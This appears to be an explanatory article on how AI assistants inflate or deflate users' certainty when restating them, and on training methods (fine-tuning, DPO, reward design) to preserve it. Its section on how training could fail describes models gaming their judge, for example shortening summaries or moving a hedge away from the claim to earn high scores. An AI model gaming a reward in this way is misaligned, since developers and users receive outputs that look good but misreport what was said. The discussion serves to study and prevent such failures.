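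Suppose a model changes the certainty of 40 claims in every 100. A checker that catches 90% of these changes and wrongly flags 13% of the other 60 claims would flag about 44 claims, 36 of them real changes. If the model rewrites the flagged claims and again gets 40% of them wrong, about 22 errors remain, including the 4 that the checker missed. If the model quotes the user's exact words instead, only those 4 remain. These rates are illustrative, though the checker's are close to those of an early version of Belem and colleagues' judge on deliberately edited sentences.

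Developers would need human raters or judges other than the checker to measure the improvement. Otherwise, a draft with an error that the checker misses would pass the check and also count as a success.

Asking the user to confirm is the most direct way to check what she meant, but the wording matters. "So the drug is causing your headaches?" invites her to agree with an overstatement. The model could instead ask, "In March you said your doctor thought the drug might be causing your headaches. Has anything changed?" This keeps the source and the doubt, and makes it easier for her to correct an old note.

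In Panthi and colleagues' test of old notes, some models always asked about the notes and one never did. GLM-5.2 asked about almost every mem0 note that included a date, so dating notes may make some models more likely to check. The test had no human users, so it can't show how often people would answer carefully or how soon the questions would annoy them.

### Length, storage and interruptions

Keeping hedges and sources adds only a few words to a note. Exact messages take more space, but storing text takes little computing compared with having a model process it. Liao and colleagues report that the average conversation in LoCoMo, a common memory test, is about 9,000 tokens (the word pieces that models read). According to Zhu and Wu, Zep used more than 600,000 tokens to turn one such conversation into memories. That figure comes from the developers of mem0, a competitor, so it should be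 read with some caution.

Keeping users' exact words adds computation mainly when a model reads them. Zhu and Wu describe one system that adds only a few hundred tokens of memory to a question, and another that loads tens of thousands on every turn. Loading a short note with a link to the original avoids most of that computation, provided the model opens the link when the wording matters. Complete messages also contain more private information than notes, so users need a way to delete both.

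Checking each restatement in both orders, as Belem and colleagues' judge does, takes two extra model calls. That could noticeably delay a live reply, but a memory writer can do it in the background after the conversation. The user is more likely to notice questions. If 30 of her requests in a month depend on old notes, an assistant that always asks would interrupt her 30 times. The assistant has more reason to ask before telling her doctor what she believes than before suggesting a breakfast recipe.

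## How could a model be trained to keep the original certainty?

No published study appears to have trained a model to preserve a speaker's certainty when it restates what they said. Belem and colleagues propose three methods but test none of them: fine-tuning on rewrites that keep the certainty, training on preferences between rewrites, and reinforcement learning that penalizes changes in certainty. The closest tested methods train models to keep summaries consistent with their sources or to express their own confidence accurately. These methods show that training can change how certain a model sounds, but not that it would preserve a user's uncertainty in a paraphrase.

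### Learning from examples

In supervised fine-tuning, developers train a model on inputs paired with good outputs so that it tends to produce similar outputs. Here, the inputs would be users' messages, and the outputs would be faithful notes, summaries and paraphrases. To create these examples, a model could draft several restatements of each message, and an LLM judge could discard any that sound more certain or less certain than the original. People would then check a sample of the rest.

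The training examples need to include firm statements as well as tentative ones. A model trained only on messages with "might" could learn to write "might" every time, and would then describe a known penicillin allergy as a possible one.

Eikema, Ilia and colleagues (2025), in *Teaching Language Models to Faithfully Express their Uncertainty*, built such examples automatically for a different purpose. They sampled ten answers from a model to each of 5,654 quiz questions and, for each answer, measured the share of the other samples that did not contradict it. They converted that share into a phrase, such as "likely" for 55% to 70%. Another model rewrote the answer to include the phrase, and the researchers fine-tuned the original model on the rewritten answers.

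They scored how well the wording matched the model's own confidence, where 0.5 means no relation and 1 means a perfect match. After training, the score for OLMo2 13B, an open model, rose from 0.52 to 0.78, compared with 0.58 when they only asked it to express uncertainty. The trained model did about as well on two other sets of quiz questions, and its accuracy fell by 0.4 to 3.3 percentage points. *MetaFaith* (2025) also found that prompting had limited benefits, raising the same score by up to 0.2, and that no prompt wording worked best for every model.

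Some of the resulting answers are strange. When asked who directed a film, the fine-tuned model replied, "It is unlikely that Bryan Elsley was the director of Two of Us." About a third of its answers on the main quiz used "impossible", the phrase for the lowest confidence. Most users would rather read "I don't know", even though the wording may match the model's confidence.

This training could even make restatements worse. If a model is 90% sure that a drug causes headaches, it might learn to write "very likely" where the user's doctor said "might". Eikema and colleagues tested only question answering, so we don't know whether this would happen.

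### Learning from pairs

To teach certainty through preference training, developers would need pairs of restatements that differ in certainty and as little else as possible:

| User's message | Preferred restatement | Rejected restatement |
|---|---|---|
| The drug might be causing my headaches. | The user says the drug might be causing the headaches. | The user says the drug is causing the headaches. |
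| The drug is causing my headaches. | The user says the drug is causing the headaches. | The user says the drug might be causing the headaches. |
| The drug might be causing my headaches. | The user says the drug might be causing the headaches. | The user says there is a remote chance the drug is causing the headaches. |

The first two rows contain the same restatements with the labels swapped. A model that always picks the hedged version gets one row wrong, so a model can reliably get both right only by using the user's message.

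*Style over Substance?* (2026), a study of how wording affects language models' reviews of research papers, shows how to make such pairs. The researchers used prompts to raise or lower a paper's expressed confidence while keeping its scope, evidence and scientific meaning fixed. They then checked that the content had stayed the same and that the numbers of hedges and boosters had changed as intended.

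A common way to train on pairs is direct preference optimization, or DPO. For any restatement *y* of a message *x*, let

g(y) = log(π(y|x) ÷ π_ref(y|x))

The loss for one pair, which training tries to reduce, is then

loss = −log σ(β × [g(y⁺) − g(y⁻)])

The terms mean the following:

- π(y|x) is the probability that the model being trained gives to the whole restatement.
- π_ref(y|x) is the probability from a frozen copy of the model, usually saved before this training began.
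- g(y) is therefore positive if the restatement has become more likely and negative if it has become less likely.
- y⁺ is the preferred restatement and y⁻ the rejected one.
- β controls how strongly the loss responds to a change in probability. A higher β generally keeps the model closer to the frozen copy.
- σ converts the result to a number between 0 and 1, and −log makes the loss small when that number is close to 1.

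The DPO loss depends only on how much the probability of the faithful restatement changes relative to that of the inflated one. Suppose β is 0.1 and the model starts by giving the faithful restatement a probability of 2% and the inflated one 4%. If training changes these to 1% and 0.2%, the loss falls from 0.69 to 0.58, even though the model now produces the faithful restatement half as often. *Reinforcement Learning for Scalable and Trustworthy Intelligent Systems* (2026) reports that DPO often lowers the probability of the preferred answer. Developers therefore need to check what the model writes as well as which restatement it ranks higher.

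DPO is also sensitive to wrong labels, according to *A Technical Survey of Reinforcement Learning Techniques for Large Language Models* (2025). That favours making training pairs by deliberate edits, because someone who has just changed "might" to "is" knows which sentence is stronger. But edited pairs cover only the errors their makers thought of.

Alternatively, a model can be trained on comparisons between its own drafts. In *Advancing Speech Summarization in Multi-modal LLMs with Reinforcement Learning* (2025), researchers sampled two summaries of each recording, had GPT-4.1 choose one, and discarded pairs with no clear preference. Training on the remaining pairs with direct preference optimization (DPO) reduced hallucinations. To preserve certainty, the judge would have to choose the draft that better matches how certain the speaker sounded, because a judge asked only for the better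 summary may penalize hedges.

### Learning from a reward

In reinforcement learning, the model writes a restatement, a program gives the restatement a score called a reward, and training makes high-scoring outputs more likely. Roit, Ferret and colleagues (2023) did this with one-sentence summaries of BBC news articles in *Factually Consistent Summarization via Reinforcement Learning with Textual Entailment Feedback*. The reward was higher when an entailment model assigned a higher probability that the article supported the summary. A second term in the reward penalized the model for drifting too far from the original summarizer.

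They compared this with the simpler remedy of training the summarizer only on the 60% of example summaries that the entailment model accepted.

| Training | Accepted by the entailment model | Fully supported, according to people |
|---|---|---|
| All examples | 63.9% | 27.3% |
| Accepted examples only | 74.5% | 31.3% |
| Entailment reward | 94.7% | 56.6% |

According to the human raters, the reward doubled the share of supported summaries, while filtering the examples changed it by no more than the margin of error. Raters also found the rewarded summaries more concise and better at covering the main points. The models were small by current standards, but the study shows that a reward can reduce unsupported content without ruining a summary.

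An entailment reward isn't enough for certainty, because it accepts deflated claims, so a model could earn a high reward by weakening everything. A reward for certainty could instead use δ, the change from the original, and penalize both directions:

r = quality − a·max(δ, 0) − b·max(−δ, 0)

The first penalty applies only if the restatement is more certain than the original claim, and the second only if it is less certain. The weights *a* and *b* set the size of each penalty. The formula is illustrative, as are the numbers below, which set *a* to 1.

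| Restatement of "My doctor said the drug might be causing my headaches" | Quality | δ | Reward if b = 1 | Reward if b = 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The user's doctor said the drug might be causing the headaches. | 0.80 | 0 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| The user's doctor said the drug is causing the headaches. | 0.85 | +0.55 | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| The user's doctor said there was perhaps some chance that the drug might be contributing to the headaches. | 0.82 | −0.15 | 0.67 | 0.82 |

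The inflated version gets a slightly higher quality score than the faithful restatement because it sounds decisive, and the over-hedged version does too because it looks thorough. If training penalizes both inflation and over-hedging, the faithful restatement scores highest overall, but if it penalizes only inflation, the over-hedged version does.

Penalizing only inflation (*b* = 0) would teach over-hedging even if all three had the same quality score, because judges make mistakes. Suppose a judge's estimate of δ is equally likely to be 0.2 too low, exactly right or 0.2 too high. With *b* = 0, a faithful restatement gets an average penalty of about 0.07, while one that is 0.2 weaker than the original gets none. With *b* = 1, the faithful restatement has the lower average penalty, about 0.13 compared with 0.20 for the weaker one.

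Unequal weights cause a milder version of the same problem. If a is the weight on inflation and b is the weight on deflation, the expected penalty, leaving quality aside, is lowest when the judge labels a share b ÷ (a + b) of restatements as inflated. If a developer weights inflation three times as heavily as deflation, that share is a quarter, and the model learns to understate slightly to avoid the larger penalty. A more accurate judge reduces how much the model needs to understate.

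The reward also has to apply to each restatement separately. If half of users say "might" and half say "is", a model that writes "probably" for everyone could misreport every user even though its average shift in certainty is zero. Belem and colleagues' instruction to preserve certainty had a similar but milder effect, roughly balancing the errors without eliminating them.

*Linguistic Calibration of Long-Form Generations* (Band, Li and colleagues, 2024) describes the same problem with a model's own confidence. A model that stated its average accuracy as its confidence in every claim would look perfectly calibrated, but its confidence would be useless for telling right claims from wrong ones.

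"Linguistic Calibration of Long-Form Generations" describes a way to reward a model for stating its certainty accurately. Llama 2 7B was first fine-tuned on paragraphs that stated how sure it was of each claim, based on how often the claim appeared in its own samples. The model then wrote a paragraph, and a second model read it and assigned probabilities to possible answers to a related question. The reward was the natural logarithm of the probability assigned to the right answer, so a probability of 90% earned −0.11 and 50% earned −0.69. The trained model was much better calibrated than versions trained only for factual accuracy, and at least about as accurate. Calibration also improved when people read the paragraphs in place of the second model.

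A similar reward might suit restatement well, though nobody appears to have tried it. A reader would see only the assistant's note and estimate the probability that the user had written "might", "probably" or "is". The reward would be the logarithm of the probability the reader gave to the user's actual wording. An assistant that wrote "probably" for every user would score badly because the reader couldn't tell the users apart.

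### Whose certainty should the wording match?

Anyone who adapts these methods would have to change their target:

| Work | What the text has to match |
|---|---|
| Roit and colleagues | What the source article supports |
| Band and colleagues | How likely the model's claims are to be correct |
| Eikema and colleagues | How consistently the model gives the same answer |
| Training for faithful restatement | How sure the speaker sounded |

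A developer could also leave the main model unchanged and correct its wording afterwards. Yeh and colleagues estimate how likely an answer is to be correct, look up five phrases that readers should associate with that probability, and have a model rewrite the answer using them. By their measures, this reduced calibration error by up to 58%. However, the same three language models scored both the list of phrases and the rewritten answers, which may exaggerate the improvement.

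When a model restates what a user said, the target would come from the user's words instead. Converting "might" into a number and then back into a phrase seems unnecessarily risky when the assistant could keep "might". Cerda-Mardini and colleagues found that models chose poorly matched phrases even when given the relevant statistics directly, so the conversion itself is a weak point. Converting may still help when the user's phrase doesn't fit, as in a translation.

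A model can also make a claim less likely to be false by making it less specific instead of hedging it. Jiang, Liu and Van Durme, in *Conformal Linguistic Calibration* (2025), trained a model to rewrite uncertain claims this way. Instead of saying that the largest American city is possibly Los Angeles, it could say that the largest American city is on the coast. This is sensible when a model answers a question itself. But if a model restated "the drug might be causing my headaches" as "something is causing the user's headaches", it would avoid a false claim about the drug by leaving out what the user suspects.

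### How the training could fail

**Copying.** The easiest way to keep a speaker's certainty is to repeat her words, which may be right for a stored quotation but not for a summary. *Parameter-Efficient Tuning Helps Language Model Alignment* (2023) gives one example of a DPO-trained summarizer that mostly copied the post it was supposed to summarize. The paper promotes a rival method, and a single example shows only that this failure can happen. In Roit and colleagues' study, the rewarded summaries took 75% of their words from the article, up from 69%, but in similarly short stretches.

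A model trained on a judge's scores can learn to produce outputs that score well without being good. At an earlier stage of training, the speech summarizer described above sometimes repeated phrases or made things up but still scored well. In Roit and colleagues' experiment, the smallest model learned to write summaries about half as long as the reference summaries, because a summary with fewer claims has fewer chances to be wrong. A model trained with a certainty judge could keep the word "might" but move it away from the claim the user was unsure about, as in "the drug is causing headaches, which might be unpleasant".

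The reward could also cover sources and limits on scope, because one based only on δ could accept "the new drug might cause headaches", which keeps the hedge but loses both. Roit and colleagues examined 60 summaries whose entailment verdict changed during training, and 27 of the changes involved omitting details such as a time, a place or the reason for an arrest. In another, the new version dropped "officials say" from a report about fighting in Kunduz and also softened the claim from repelling the Taliban to battling them, and the entailment model accepted it.

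Training a model to express its certainty can make its writing less readable. In a sample biography from Band and colleagues' model, six of the seven sentences include the model's level of confidence, some as a percentage. That may be useful in a medical report, but few people would want a summary of their own message to read like that.

A held-out evaluation, which uses messages and raters that played no part in training, could test for each of these:

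| Failure | Test | Sign of trouble |
|---|---|---|
| Copying | Long, rambling messages to restate in one short sentence | Long copied passages, or missing main points |
| Exploiting the judge | Ratings from panels of about ten people and a judge from another model family | The training judge's scores improve but the other ratings don't |
| Widening scope | Messages that name a source, a condition and a time limit, with readers answering questions about each from the restatement alone | Readers know the claim is uncertain but not who made it or when it applies |
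| Losing readability | Readers compare restatements from before and after training, and answer questions about them | Readers take longer, make more mistakes or prefer the old version |

The test messages should include hedges that weren't in the training examples, such as "I have a hunch", as well as firm statements and polite uses of "maybe". The test should also include at least one new task, because a model trained only on paraphrases might preserve the original certainty in paraphrases but not in memory notes.

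After Roit and colleagues' training, the entailment model that served as the training judge accepted 94.7% of summaries, while people judged only 56.6% fully supported. The gap was about 38 percentage points, but it was already about 37 before training because people were stricter than the model. Researchers should therefore collect both kinds of judgment before training, or they could mistake an existing disagreement for evidence that the summarizer learned to exploit the judge.

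### What OpenAI's guidelines ask for

OpenAI's Model Spec is a public document describing how the company's models should behave. *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0* lists "Avoid overstepping" and "Express uncertainty" among the rules in the February 2025 version. Under the rule on overstepping, the assistant should not change parts of a text that the user didn't ask it to change. Deleting a student's "perhaps" during a grammar check would break that rule. The rule is harder to apply to a summary, where the user has asked for changes without saying which words matter.

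OpenAI's rule on expressing uncertainty mainly concerns the assistant's own doubts. The October 2025 version includes expressing uncertainty among the ways to limit harm from an assistant's mistakes (OpenAI, 2025). A model could express its own doubts perfectly and still restate a user's suspicion as fact.

OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* (2026) describe a later revision of the document, made in August, that clarifies how assistants should handle false or unsupported premises. If a model applied such guidance to note-taking, it could correct users' beliefs even more often instead of recording them. Releasebot's *OpenAI Models Updates & Release Notes* (2026) lists a further revision on 29 October, with clearer guidance on human intent, memory and personalization.

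Developers who want to train a model to restate claims faithfully need a specific rule that a grader can apply. For example, the rule could require a restatement to keep the speaker's certainty, source and limits on scope unless the user asks for a change. It could also count added doubt as an error, just like added certainty.
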